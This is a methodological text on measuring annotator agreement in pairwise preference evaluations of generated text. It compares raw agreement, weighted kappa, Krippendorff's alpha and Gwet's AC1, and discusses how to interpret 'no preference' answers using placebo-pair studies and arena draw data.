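Raw agreement and strong disagreement can even rank real comparisons in opposite orders. *DiRAFT* (Zhang, Gao and Shiao, 2026) tested a method for writing artificial transcripts of calls between an investment company and its clients. The method learns from many real calls which topic tends to follow which. Two annotators compared its transcripts with those of three alternatives, judging 100 pairs per alternative.

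| Alternative method | Raw agreement | Strong disagreement | Tie disagreement | Within-item variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generic prompt | 57% | 4% | 39% | 0.28 |
| Outline taken from one real call | 55% | 5% | 40% | 0.30 |
| Topics that often occur together | 59% | 10% | 31% | 0.36 |

The last comparison has the highest raw agreement because annotators disagreed less about ties. It also has the highest rate of strong disagreement, with annotators naming opposite winners more than twice as often as in the comparison with a generic prompt.

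The new method won the last comparison more narrowly, which left more room for opposite choices. The difference therefore doesn't mean the annotators judged that comparison less carefully. If they had kept the same totals but answered independently, they would have named opposite winners on about 11 items in the comparison with the generic prompt and 22 in the one with the co-occurring topics. Both observed figures are well below these. The rate of strong disagreement depends on how evenly matched the systems are as well as on the annotators.

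### Can tie disagreements be ignored?

It may seem reasonable to count disagreements over a tie as agreement if they are mostly harmless. *Single- vs. Dual-Prompt Dialogue Generation with LLMs for Job Interviews* (De Baer, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2025) counted them this way for two LLM judges, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3. The judges compared pairs of artificial job interviews written by four methods and either chose the one less likely to be AI-generated or called a tie.

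Across the six pairings of methods, raw agreement between the judges ranged from 30.5% to 76.5%. When the researchers counted a tie by either judge as agreement, it rose to between 86.5% and 99%. They concluded that the judges agree closely once the measure allows for uncertainty.

Lenient agreement can be high even when judges often pick opposite winners. On the least favourable pairing, raw agreement was 30.5% and lenient agreement was 86.5%, so the judges named opposite winners in the remaining 13.5% of comparisons. They named the same winner in at most 30.5%, and in fewer if some of those matches were shared ties. When both judges named a winner, they therefore contradicted each other at least 31% of the time. On the most favourable pairing, the same calculation gives a minimum of only 1.3%, and the judges did agree there.

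De Baer and colleagues suggest that a tie may express uncertainty. If so, and if both judges were uncertain about the same interviews, their ties should often coincide. GPT-4o called a tie on 32% of comparisons and Llama 3.3 on 17%, a total of 49%. The published agreement rates imply that, averaged over the six pairings, exactly one judge called a tie on 37% of comparisons. The remaining 12 points count each shared tie twice, so both judges called a tie on only about 6% of comparisons. That is close to the 5.4% expected if their ties were unrelated, so a tie from one judge barely helped predict a tie from the other.

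Annotators can also raise lenient agreement by giving less information. The table compares Ana's answers in Matrix A with those of three versions of Ben: the original, the cautious one and one who answers "tie" to everything.

| Ben's behaviour | Raw agreement | Half credit for tie disagreements | Lenient agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in Matrix A | 61% | 75.5% | 90% |
| Cautious | 42.5% | 69% | 95% |
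| Always "tie" | 24% | 62% | 100% |

If Ben always answers "tie", he gets a perfect lenient score. Half credit puts the three versions of Ben in a sensible order, but this one still scores 62% without reading anything. Casu and colleagues correct their half-credit score for chance partly because an uncorrected score would reward a judge for calling more ties than the people it is compared with.

Tie disagreements also affect the result directly. They make up 42% of the within-item variance in Matrix A, and counting an item as a tie instead of a win may change a system's win rate.

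### Reporting the strong disagreement rate

Lenient agreement is 100% minus the share of strong disagreements among all items. Reporting that share alone would therefore have the same weakness, because an annotator could reduce it to zero by always choosing "tie". A report should also give the share among jointly decisive items, which are those where both annotators named a winner.

The rate over all items measures how much of the evaluation contains a direct contradiction, while the rate over jointly decisive items measures how often annotators contradict each other when both pick a winner. Ben's extra caution halved the first rate but didn't change the second.

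But the second rate, which covers only jointly decisive items, can also be misleading. Ben's extra ties fell evenly across his decisive choices. If he had instead called ties on the hardest items and named winners only on the obvious ones, this rate would have improved without any change in his judgment. It therefore makes sense to report both rates with each annotator's tie rate.

| Comparison | Strong disagreement, all items | Strong disagreement, jointly decisive items | Tie rates |
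|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix A | 10% | 16% | 24% and 25% |
| Matrix A, cautious Ben | 5% | 16% | 24% and 62.5% |
| Matrix B | 29% | 36% | 15% and 15% |
| MT-Bench, first turn (reconstructed) | 13% | 19% | 21% on average |
| Zhang and colleagues, generic prompt | 4% | 8% | 33% and 30% |
| Zhang and colleagues, co-occurring topics | 10% | 18% | 27% and 30% |

In Matrix B, about 80% of items were jointly decisive (29% divided by 36%), so the other 20% contain at least one tie. The two tie rates add up to 30%, which counts shared ties twice. Shared ties are therefore 10% of items and tie disagreements another 10%, which leaves raw agreement of 61%.

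Reports should also give the number of jointly decisive items, because it can be small. The 8% in the generic-prompt comparison is 4 of 49 items, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 19%. The figure for the co-occurring topics is 10 of 56 items, with an interval of about 10% to 30%. The intervals overlap, so the difference between the two comparisons could be due to chance.

When researchers compare groups instead of individuals, they also need to say how they settled splits within a group. Jha tested several rules on 10,461 comparisons, each judged by two experts and two crowdworkers. The two experts disagreed about half the time, so the rule often decided the expert label. When every split counted as a tie, experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 2.5% of comparisons. When a split went to A if either person had chosen it, and otherwise to B, they chose opposite winners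 on 29.8%.

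## Which agreement statistic should be reported?

When annotators choose between X, a tie and Y, the most useful single number is a coefficient that penalises strong disagreements (X versus Y) more than tie disagreements (a tie versus X or Y). Quadratically weighted kappa and the ordinal version of Krippendorff's alpha both do this. Plain kappa penalises both kinds of disagreement equally and gives nearly the same value for Matrix A and Matrix B.

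Most of these coefficients have the same form. They compare the raw agreement $p_o$ with the agreement $p_e$ that chance would produce:

$$\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement at the level expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than that. The coefficients differ mainly in how they calculate chance agreement.

### Cohen's kappa, plain and weighted

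Cohen's kappa is for two annotators. It assumes that each keeps their own answer frequencies but that their answers are unrelated. In Matrix A, Ana and Ben each chose X on 43% of items, so by chance they would both choose X on 0.43 × 0.43, or 18.5%. They would both call a tie on 0.24 × 0.25 = 6.0% and both choose Y on 0.33 × 0.32 = 10.6%. Expected agreement is the sum, about 0.35, and

$$\kappa = \frac{0.61-0.3505}{1-0.3505} = 0.40$$

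Ana and Ben therefore achieved 40% of the agreement available beyond chance.

Weighted kappa penalizes some disagreements more than others. The penalty is 0 when two annotators agree and 1 when they prefer opposite outputs. When only one of them calls a tie, the penalty is ½ with linear weights and ¼ with quadratic weights. The coefficient is 1 minus the observed penalty divided by the penalty expected if the annotators' answers were unrelated.

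| Share of items | Matrix A, observed | Matrix A, expected | Matrix B, observed | Matrix B, expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 61% | 35.05% | 61% | 38.8% |
| Tie disagreement | 29% | 37% | 10% | 25.5% |
| Strong disagreement | 10% | 27.95% | 29% | 35.7% |

For Matrix A, the linear and quadratic versions are

$$1-\frac{0.29/2+0.10}{0.37/2+0.2795} = 1-\frac{0.245}{0.4645} = 0.47$$

$$1-\frac{0.29/4+0.10}{0.37/4+0.2795} = 1-\frac{0.1725}{0.372} = 0.54$$

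Another option is to drop every item with a tie and calculate plain kappa on the rest. In Matrix A, Ana and Ben both picked a winner on 122 items, and they agree on 102 of them, or 83.6%. Expected agreement on those items is 51.0%, so kappa is 0.67.

| Coefficient | Matrix A | Matrix B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain kappa | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Linearly weighted kappa | 0.47 | 0.30 |
| Quadratically weighted kappa | 0.54 | 0.25 |
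| Plain kappa, jointly decisive items | 0.67 | 0.27 |

Among the coefficients that use all 200 items, only the weighted ones differ clearly between Matrix A and Matrix B. Weighting raises the coefficient for Matrix A because strong disagreements there are only about a third as common as expected by chance. In Matrix B they are about four-fifths as common as expected by chance, so weighting lowers the coefficient.

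Kappa on jointly decisive items separates the matrices even more, but it contains no information about ties. The cautious version of Ben still gets 0.67, from half as many items. If Ben answered "tie" to everything, kappa could not be computed because there would be no jointly decisive items.

The choice between linear and quadratic weights depends on the purpose. Linear weights match the half-credit score that Casu and colleagues corrected for chance. Quadratic weights match the within-item variance, so they suit an evaluation whose main result is an average over many items.

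### Scott's pi, Fleiss' kappa, Krippendorff's alpha and Gwet's AC1

Scott's pi also compares two annotators, but it calculates chance agreement as if both drew their answers from the same pooled frequencies. Ana's and Ben's totals nearly match in Matrix A, so this assumption makes almost no difference there, and pi is also 0.40.

Kappa and pi differ for Ana and the cautious Ben, who calls far more ties than she does. Their raw agreement is 42.5%. Chance agreement is 29.5% when calculated from their separate totals, which gives a kappa of 0.18, and 35.1% when calculated from their pooled totals, which gives a pi of 0.11. Kappa is higher because its chance correction allows for the gap in tie rates, while under pi that gap counts as part of the disagreement.

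Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi to three or more annotators. For each item, it takes the share of annotator pairs that gave the same answer. If three people answer X, X and tie, one of the three pairs agrees and the item scores ⅓. The annotators can change from item to item, but every item must have the same number of answers.

Krippendorff's alpha allows any number of annotators and copes with missing answers. It is 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement, with expected disagreement based on pooled frequencies and a small correction for sample size. The analyst chooses how far apart two answers are:

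- The nominal version treats all disagreements alike. It gives 0.40 for Matrix A.
- The interval version squares the difference between the +1, 0 and −1 scores. It equals 1 minus the within-item variance divided by the variance of all the scores. For Matrix A this is 1 − 0.345/0.746 = 0.54, and for Matrix B it is 0.25.
- The ordinal version uses only the order of the answers and calculates their distances from how often annotators used each one. It gives 0.54 and 0.26.

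For two annotators, nominal alpha is Scott's pi plus the small correction. For Ana and the cautious Ben, alpha is 0.12, close to pi (0.11) and well below Cohen's kappa (0.18). *Counting on Consensus* (James, 2026), a survey of agreement measures for language data, incorrectly equates two-annotator nominal alpha with Cohen's kappa.

Gwet's AC1 uses a different model of chance. If $\pi_q$ is the pooled share of answer $q$ and there are $Q$ possible answers, expected agreement is

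$$p_e = \frac{1}{Q-1}\sum_q \pi_q(1-\pi_q)$$

AC1's expected agreement is highest when annotators use all the answers equally often and falls towards zero as one answer becomes dominant, whereas in kappa and pi it rises towards 1. AC1 is therefore much less sensitive to a dominant answer, but it still counts all disagreements equally. It is 0.42 for Matrix A and slightly higher, 0.44, for Matrix B, which has three times as many strong disagreements. AC2 is a weighted version for ordered answers.

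| Coefficient | Answers expected by chance | Annotators | Missing answers | Distance between answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen's kappa | Each annotator's own frequencies | The same two throughout | No | In the weighted version |
| Scott's pi | Pooled frequencies | Two | No | No |
| Fleiss' kappa | Pooled frequencies | A fixed number per item, who may rotate | No | No |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Pooled frequencies, corrected for sample size | Two or more, in any number | Yes | Yes |
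| Gwet's AC1 | Less agreement when one answer dominates | Two or more | Yes | In AC2 |

Quadratically weighted kappa is a good choice for two annotators who judge every item. If many annotators rotate and some items have more judgments than others, ordinal or interval alpha is better, because Fleiss' kappa requires the same number of judgments for every item and ignores the order of the answer categories. Alpha also makes sense when two annotators represent a larger pool, because a difference in their judging habits is a reason to expect different results from other annotators and should therefore lower the coefficient.

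### Why kappa can be near zero when almost everyone agrees

*PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested whether AI assistants disregard a user's remembered preference when it should not guide an answer. Two people checked the test material. Among other things, they judged whether a request was natural and answerable in each of 400 situations. One accepted 397 and the other 394.

| | Second annotator: acceptable | Second annotator: not acceptable | Total |
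|---|---|---|---|
| First annotator: acceptable | 391 | 6 | 397 |
| First annotator: not acceptable | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Total | 394 | 6 | 400 |

The two annotators agreed on 391 of 400 situations (97.75%). But because both accepted nearly everything, they would be expected to agree on 97.77% by chance, so kappa is −0.01. On another check, one annotator accepted all 200 pairs of situations and the other accepted 199, so raw agreement was 99.5% but kappa was exactly 0. Both annotators also marked all 400 preferences as still valid. Expected agreement is then 1, and kappa is undefined because its formula divides by zero.

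The same two people also judged whether the preference should apply in each situation, using material designed so that about half the answers would be yes. Raw agreement was 99.25%, slightly lower than on the check where kappa was 0, but kappa was 0.985.

Statisticians often call this the kappa paradox or the prevalence problem. The low value is still informative because, as Lu and colleagues point out, agreement on the common answer doesn't establish agreement on the exceptions. These annotators never rejected the same request, and the AC1 of 0.98 for the same table doesn't reveal that failure. Kappa gives the better warning when the purpose is to find bad requests, but raw agreement and the table are enough to confirm that most requests are fine.

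### Dominant systems and the choice of labels

The prevalence problem arises in pairwise evaluation when one system is much better. Suppose Ana and Ben judge 200 items under forced choice. Each prefers X on 191 of them, and they never both prefer the other system on the same item. They agree on 182 items, or 91%. Chance agreement is 91.4%, so kappa is −0.05, although both annotators prefer X on almost every item.

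Suppose the analyst instead records the same choices as "left" and "right", and both annotators saw each item in the same random order. Each side is chosen about half the time, so expected agreement drops to about 50% and kappa becomes about 0.82, even though the judgments are the same.

The two figures measure different things. Because the systems' names are hidden, an annotator who chose without reading would pick X only about half the time, and 91% agreement is high compared with that kind of guessing. Kappa calculated on system names measures whether Ana and Ben agree about which items are exceptions to X's lead, and they don't. Coding by side has its own drawback, because a shared position bias would raise the figure.

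For closely matched systems, it hardly matters which one is labelled "A", and quadratically weighted kappa for Matrix A is 0.54 either way. The choice matters more in studies that pool many pairs of systems into one coefficient, where "A" may mean the first system shown, the stronger system or the one that comes first alphabetically, so a report should include the rule for assigning the label.

### Uniform guessing is too easy to beat

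Some researchers compare their annotators' agreement with the agreement expected from uniform random guessing. *Social Arena* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses this baseline for comparisons of replies from language models playing characters in social situations. Three annotators judged each item, and each chose A, B, both good or both poor. If they guessed uniformly, all three would match with probability 4 × (¼)³, or 6.25%.

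| Pattern | Uniform guessing | Observed | Unrelated answers with the observed vote shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three match | 6.25% | 39.18% | 14–15% |
| Exactly two match | 56.25% | 52.54% | 64–68% |
| All three differ | 37.50% | 8.29% | 18–21% |

Full agreement is about 2.7 times what chance would produce if the baseline uses the annotators' actual vote shares. Wang and colleagues note that it is more than six times the uniform baseline, which treats the four answers as equally likely. B received 43.63% of votes and A 39.23%, which leaves about 17% for "both good" and "both poor" together. The last column uses these shares and assumes they apply to the same votes as the agreement patterns. Its ranges cover different ways of splitting the remaining 17%.

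Agreement between pairs of annotators is 39.18% + 52.54%/3, or 56.7%, because only one of the three pairs agrees when exactly two annotators match. Correcting for uniform guessing gives a coefficient of 0.42, while Fleiss' kappa is about 0.31 or 0.32. The annotators still agree well beyond chance, but by less than the uniform baseline suggests.

The coefficient based on uniform guessing is Bennett, Alpert and Goldstein's S, from 1954. Its expected agreement is 1 divided by the number of possible answers, so S is 0.415 for both Matrix A and Matrix B. S would rise to 0.48 if Ana and Ben had been offered a fourth answer that neither of them ever chose.

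### Where labels such as "moderate" come from

Many papers translate a coefficient into words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, which has been cited more than 92,000 times. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate" and up to 0.80 "substantial", and higher values are "almost perfect". According to *Measuring agreement among several raters*, the scale was meant for Cohen's kappa on tables with two possible answers and rests on Landis and Koch's personal experience, with no supporting evidence.

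Such a word means little unless the coefficient is named. Agreement in Matrix A is "fair" by plain kappa, "moderate" by either weighted version and "substantial" on jointly decisive items. Krippendorff's thresholds are stricter. He advises discarding data below about 0.67, drawing only tentative conclusions up to 0.80, and treating higher values as good. All four coefficients for Matrix A fall below 0.67, although the one for jointly decisive items is close, at 0.665.

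The choice of coefficient can also change the label given to agreement in real data. In *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1*, where clinicians diagnosed personality disorders, one pair's agreement on schizoid personality disorder was "moderate" by kappa (0.565) and "substantial" by AC1 (0.757). *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that the Landis and Koch labels are inappropriate for AC1 for this reason, but researchers still use them with Gwet's coefficients. For example, *Can ChatGPT write better scientific titles?* had 21 people rate titles written by AI and by humans, and described weighted Gwet coefficients of 0.54 to 0.70 as "moderate to substantial" agreement.

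Even a scale of labels made for the right coefficient would not fit every purpose. *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics* gives the example of heart-rate measurements, where an agreement level of 0.70 may be acceptable for recreational runners but probably not in medicine. In a preference evaluation, the agreement needed depends on how far apart the systems are and how many judgments contribute to the result, and the labels account for neither.

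### Correlation or agreement?

In *Agreement is overrated*, Amidei, Piwek and Willis (2019) argued that evaluators of generated language demand overly high agreement coefficients. They surveyed 135 papers with human evaluations, published between 2008 and 2018. Only 24 reported agreement, and most of the values fell below Krippendorff's threshold. Applying that threshold strictly would have meant discarding most of the evaluation data for which agreement was reported.

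Their explanation is that people can hold different but equally valid opinions about whether a text is fluent or easy to understand, and one judge may be stricter than another. Expecting identical ratings is therefore unrealistic, and the judges need only be consistent relative to each other. A correlation coefficient measures this consistency by how well one judge's ratings predict another's.

Flickr-8k is an example of a dataset with low agreement but high correlation. Three experts rated its 5,822 image descriptions from 1 to 4. Fleiss' kappa was 0.52, low enough to discard the data. But when the experts disagreed, the second consistently gave higher ratings than the first, and the third higher than the second. The correlation, measured by Goodman and Kruskal's gamma, was 0.98.

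Gamma counts how often two judges put a pair of items in the same order and how often in opposite orders, ignoring any pair that either judge rated equally. Amidei and colleagues chose it because their data contained many equal ratings, and they acknowledge that it tends to give higher values than other correlation coefficients. For Matrix A, gamma is 0.68, while Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, is 0.54.

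Part of the argument also holds for pairwise preferences. Ben's threshold for calling ties affects gamma, which measures order, less than plain kappa, which measures exact matches. When he becomes more cautious, kappa falls from 0.40 to 0.18, while gamma falls only from 0.68 to 0.57.

But a judge who adds a point to every rating of single texts still ranks the systems the same way. In pairwise comparison, the middle of the scale means a tie, so shifting every answer one step toward X or Y can change which system wins. Suppose Ana chooses X on 100 items, a tie on 50 and Y on 50. Ben calls a tie wherever Ana chose X, and picks Y everywhere else. Gamma is a perfect 1.0 and Pearson's correlation is 0.90, even though Ana prefers X by 100 to 50 and Ben prefers Y by 100 to 0.

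Plain kappa for this example is 0. Quadratically weighted kappa is 0.50 because Ana and Ben never name opposite winners on the same item. So a weighted coefficient can also miss a consistent lean towards one system, which is visible in the row and column totals of the confusion matrix.

Correlation can also make weak agreement look better than it is. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) re-examined their earlier evaluation of eight language models that summarised the emotion of a sentence in emojis. Three fluent Bangla speakers had rated every model's output for 290 sentences on a five-point scale, giving 6,960 ratings. Pearson correlations between pairs of raters were 0.17, 0.18 and 0.17, which the researchers had first described as low but positive agreement.

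Ordinal alpha for the same ratings was 0.014, with a 95% interval from −0.011 to 0.039. The raters used the scale very differently, with average ratings of 2.86, 4.35 and 3.31. Such differences lower alpha but don't affect Pearson's correlation. For one pair of raters, the correlation was 0.166 and alpha was −0.109.

Agreement in this evaluation is poor even if we ignore differences in the raters' generosity. Those differences arguably do no harm here, since all three people rated all eight models, so it is fair to object to relying on alpha alone. But the correlations were also low, and the raters disagreed about the order of the models. Sadab and Sakhawat compared each pair of raters' rankings with Kendall's correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. The values were −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00.

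Amidei and colleagues want researchers to report both correlation and agreement coefficients, although their title suggests abandoning agreement. Reporting both is sensible for ratings of single texts, because a high correlation with low agreement suggests that annotators differ in strictness, while low values of both suggest a deeper problem. For pairwise choices, the confusion matrix and a weighted agreement coefficient already give most of that information, so a correlation adds little.

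### An interval for the coefficient

A coefficient calculated from 200 items would come out differently with another 200. James recommends a confidence interval over a p-value, which can show that agreement differs from chance but not how precise the estimate is. The usual method is the bootstrap:

1. Draw 200 items at random from the original 200, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some items appear several times and others not at all.
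2. Build the confusion matrix for this sample and calculate the coefficient.
3. Repeat this several thousand times.
4. Take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

When the analyst draws an item, all its annotators' answers have to stay together. Drawing each annotator's answers separately would destroy the agreement the coefficient measures.

A standard large-sample formula gives an interval for quadratically weighted kappa of about 0.42 to 0.65 for Matrix A and about 0.11 to 0.39 for Matrix B. A bootstrap should give similar results. These intervals don't overlap, whereas those for plain kappa overlap almost entirely, so 200 items are enough to distinguish the two matrices with weighted kappa but not with plain kappa.

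The bootstrap should resample related items together. Lu and colleagues had two situations for every request, so they resampled whole pairs of situations 5,000 times and obtained an interval of 0.965 to 1.000 around their kappa of 0.985. In a preference evaluation that compares several pairs of systems on the same prompts, the analyst should resample prompts and keep all the comparisons for each one.

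This interval reflects only the uncertainty from the choice of items. It treats Ana and Ben as fixed, so it doesn't show how much the coefficient would change with two other annotators. Judging more items narrows the interval but doesn't make Ana and Ben more representative of the annotator pool.

### A minimum report

A report on agreement in a pairwise evaluation should contain at least these five things:

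- **The confusion matrix**, in counts, with the answers in the order X, tie, Y. Readers can calculate any other coefficient from it, and the totals show each annotator's tie rate and lean.
- **Raw agreement**, with the number of possible answers.
- **The strong disagreement rate**, as a share of all items and of jointly decisive items.
- **One ordinal coefficient**, by its full name and with its weights or distances. "Kappa = 0.54" could refer to any of several calculations.
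- **A 95% interval for that coefficient**, with a note of what the bootstrap resampled.

The report for Matrix A can consist of the matrix and the following two sentences. Two annotators chose X, a tie or Y on each of 200 items; they gave the same answer on 61% and picked opposite winners on 10%, or 16% of the 122 items where both named a winner. Quadratically weighted Cohen's kappa, calculated on system names, was 0.54 (95% interval over items about 0.42 to 0.65).

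## What does a "no preference" answer mean?

Annotators choose "tie" when they find two outputs equal, but also when they are unsure, tired or lack the knowledge to judge. Weighted coefficients treat every tie as a judgement that the outputs are equal, placing it halfway between X and Y. The annotator's reason affects whether a tie is evidence that two systems are equally good, and how the annotator would have answered without a tie option.

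### Six reasons for the same answer

| Reason for choosing "tie" | Example | Likely answer if forced to choose |
|---|---|---|
| The outputs look the same | Both name the same capital city in one sentence | Random |
| They differ, but the advantages cancel out | One recipe is clearer, the other more complete | Depends on which advantage the annotator thinks of last |
| Both are good | Two accurate, natural translations | A slight preference, if any |
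| Both are bad | Two proofs, each with a fatal error | The less bad one, if either |
| The annotator can't tell | A layperson compares two answers about contract law | A guess, perhaps based on length or tone |
| The annotator wants to move on | Two long essays at the end of a shift | Whatever takes least effort |

Annotators may choose "no preference" because they can't tell which answer is better or because they want to move on. Those ties reflect the annotator and give no evidence about the systems, but in the data file they look just like a careful judgment that two answers are equal.

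Some guidelines try to separate the reasons for a "no preference" answer. *Can Language Models Imagine Without Seeing?* (2026), which tests how well language models invent ideas for images, allows a tie if both responses are similarly strong, similarly weak or have advantages that cancel out. Annotators may not use a tie to express uncertainty when one response is clearly better. If a response is cut off or the task is ambiguous, they flag the item and, where possible, still choose A, B or a tie.

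*Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) reserves "tie" for two equally good responses, but its fourth label is "both bad / cannot judge". If annotators used that label more often for one set of questions, the models might have done worse on those questions, or the questions might have been harder to judge.

Another approach is to ask about the reasons directly. Annotators for *Beyond the Binary* (2024) answered two questions: whether a prompt has only one correct response, and whether two outputs clearly differ or have essentially the same content with minor variations in style. If an annotator calls a tie on outputs that other people can easily tell apart, the annotator probably didn't do so because the outputs looked the same.

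### Preferences between identical products

Consumer researchers have studied "no preference" answers with placebo pairs, in which people unknowingly compare two samples of the same product. If their answers reflected only differences between the samples, nearly all would choose "no preference".

Most people who compare two identical samples do not choose "no preference" when it is offered. Jeon, Kim and colleagues (2003), in *Consumers Report Preferences When They Should Not*, gave more than 2,000 people paired preference tests with identical samples. When the samples were potato chips and the response sheet had a single "no preference" option, about 30% of people chose it. Placing the option first, second or third on the sheet made no significant difference. Korean consumers chose it less often than Americans.

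Offering two or three "no preference" options raised the share of "no preference" answers to as much as about 60%, although the chips were still identical. In language model evaluations that offer "both good" and "both bad", the extra option may likewise raise the tie rate by itself, so their tie rates can't safely be compared with those of an evaluation that has only one tie button.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2008), in *Paired preference tests using placebo pairs and different response options*, found that a majority of consumers reported preferences between identical chips, juices and cookies. They attribute these false preferences to the test's hidden demands, because a person asked which sample they prefer may feel that they ought to prefer one. People reported slightly fewer false preferences when they instead rated how much they liked each sample. A six-point scale produced the fewest,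 because a scale with fewer points makes it easier to give two samples the same rating.

Someone who answers "no preference" may still perceive a difference. Compusense's *Investigating preference and discrimination via tetradic preference testing* (2015) describes tests that combine real and placebo pairs. Compusense (2018) presented results for classic and lightly salted chips, and for fruit drinks with 7% and 8% sugar. Fewer than 30% of consumers chose "no preference" in any type of test, and some of those who did could tell the products apart and others could not. Some people who answered consistently within one type of test contradicted themselves in another.

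### Testing a real pair against a placebo pair

The share of people who report a preference between identical products depends on the type of product. *Paired preference data with a no-preference option* (Christensen, Ennis and colleagues, 2014) calls the share expected within a product category the "identicality norm". The norm replaces the assumption that everyone without a real preference will say so.

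In this invented example, 200 people compare a placebo pair and 200 other people compare products X and Y:

| | First product | No preference | Second product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo pair | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| X and Y | 82 | 40 | 78 |

X leads Y by only four votes, but fewer people chose "no preference" than with the placebo. To test whether the two rows differ, a researcher can use a chi-squared test, which divides the squared gap between each observed and expected count by the expected count and adds up the results. If the placebo counts serve as the expected counts, this gives

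$$\frac{(82-70)^2}{70} + \frac{(40-60)^2}{60} + \frac{(78-70)^2}{70} \approx 9.6$$

The 5% threshold with two degrees of freedom is 6.0, so the difference looks significant. But the placebo counts come from only 200 people and would differ in another 200. A test that treats both rows as samples gives 5.4, which is below the threshold.

Christensen and colleagues show that an earlier test based on the norm produces too many false positives unless the norm comes from a very large sample. If a test treats the norm as exact and the placebo group is as large as the real one, sampling error roughly doubles the statistic, and the false-positive rate is an estimated 22% instead of 5%. With a placebo group ten times as large, it is about 7%. Christensen and colleagues compared five chi-squared tests and identified two that work well at sample sizes common in consumer research.

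If the difference in the example were real, X and Y would not be interchangeable, even though they get almost the same number of votes. Some people would prefer X and others Y, and their preferences would cancel out in the total. Detecting such groups is one of the main uses of the norm, and it doesn't require repeating the test.

Placebo pairs can also identify people who avoid the "no preference" option. Sung, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Paired Preference Tests*, explain that researchers can then exclude these people. However, such screening often leaves only 20–35% of the original sample.

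### How would people without a preference vote if forced?

S. H. Odesky claimed in 1967 that if people who choose "no preference" were forced to pick, they would split between the products in the same proportions as everyone else. For example, if 64% of those who name a winner choose X, then 64% of those with no preference would too.

Whether this holds depends on why people choose "no preference". If they only want to finish quickly, and are otherwise like everyone else, their careful answers would probably split in the same proportions as everyone else's. If they see no difference, they would guess, and the split would be about even. If they see a difference too small to mention, the split should be somewhere between those two.

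Suppose 1,000 people compare X and Y. The differences they perceive follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and an average of 0.25 in X's favour. They choose "no preference" when the difference is smaller than 0.5.

| Perceived difference | Answer with a tie option | Forced answer | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly favours X | X | X | 403 |
| Slightly favours X | No preference | X | 197 |
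| Slightly favours Y | No preference | Y | 174 |
| Clearly favours Y | Y | Y | 226 |

Of the 629 people who name a winner, 64% choose X. If forced to choose, only 53% of the other 371 would pick X, so X's overall share would be 60%. Assigning those 371 votes in Odesky's proportions would overstate X's lead.

The market researchers Baumgardner and Tatham call this kind of proportional assignment "especially dangerous" because it can easily make equal products look different. It counts "no preference" answers as preferences and always assigns most of them to the product that is already ahead.

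An experiment can test Odesky's claim by randomly assigning people to two groups, one with a tie option and one that must choose. If X gets 40.3% of answers in the first group, 37.1% are ties, and X gets 60% in the second group, then X's implied share of the neutral votes is (60 − 40.3)/37.1, or 53%. But even with 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval runs from about 43% to 64%, so it takes a very large experiment to distinguish an even split from a proportional one.

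### What draws mean on arena sites

Arena sites use a rating system to rank models from visitors' votes. The Elo system, which comes from chess, treats a draw as evidence that the two models are equally strong, so the higher-rated model loses points and the lower-rated one gains them.

In 2025, researchers examined three arena datasets in which 30–40% of votes were draws. They suspected that draws depend more on the question than on whether the two models are equally strong. If a user asks for the capital of France, a strong model and a weak one will both answer "Paris", and the user has no reason to prefer either. A draw on that question is no reason to move the models' ratings closer together.

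Draws were 1.37 times as likely on queries rated very easy and 1.35 times as likely on highly objective ones. They were only weakly related to how close the two models' ratings were. When the researchers stopped updating ratings after draws, all four rating systems they tested predicted vote outcomes, including draws, more accurately, with a relative improvement of 1–3%.

These effects are modest. If 32% of votes on other queries were draws, a ratio of 1.37 would mean 44% on very easy ones, so most very easy queries would still produce a winner. A relative improvement of 1–3% would raise an accuracy of 50% to between 50.5% and 51.5%. This improvement suggests that the usual update after a draw is too large or misdirected, but it does not show that draws contain no information about the models.

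A language model also rated how easy and objective each query was, and its ratings may not match what people find easy. Random errors in the ratings would usually make the association look weaker than it is. Systematic errors could create a false association, for example if the model rated short queries as easy and visitors called more draws on short queries because the answers were short too.

*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, by contrast, found more ties between closely matched models. Across pairs of models, the correlation between the tie rate and the winner's lead was −0.575.

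Both findings can be true. A tie rate averages over hundreds of votes, so much of the variation between questions cancels out and the effect of the models' relative strength becomes visible. For a single vote, the question may matter far more than relative strength. Even closely matched models typically tied in only about a fifth of votes, so knowing that two models are close does little to help predict whether the next vote will be a tie.

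The two analyses may not count the same votes either. Ties were far rarer in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* than in the three arena datasets, perhaps because it left out "both bad". An easy question should produce ties between two good answers, while a very hard one could produce ties between two bad ones. Counting both kinds together makes it harder to see how difficulty affects ties.

A draw is therefore reasonable evidence that two outputs were about equally good or bad, provided the visitor read them, but weak evidence that the two models are equally good in general. The 2025 results support the second point and don't contradict the first.

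### Tie rates depend on the annotator and the instructions

Tie rates varied widely among experts in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor*, although the five experts on each panel compared the same pairs of Chinese paintings. Some experts probably had a higher threshold for naming a winner. Carelessness doesn't obviously explain the variation, because the software made them look at each pair for at least ten seconds, and they gave the same answer on 78% to 93% of repeated pairs.

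Instructions can move this threshold. *Aya Model* (2024) told annotators to use ties "sparingly, only if you really can't decide", but also to choose "both good" if the two outputs met the guidelines to a similar extent. An annotator who follows the first instruction will call fewer ties than one who follows the second. By contrast, *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* told annotators that they didn't have to force a preference between equivalent answers. A difference in tie rates between two such evaluations could come entirely from their instructions.

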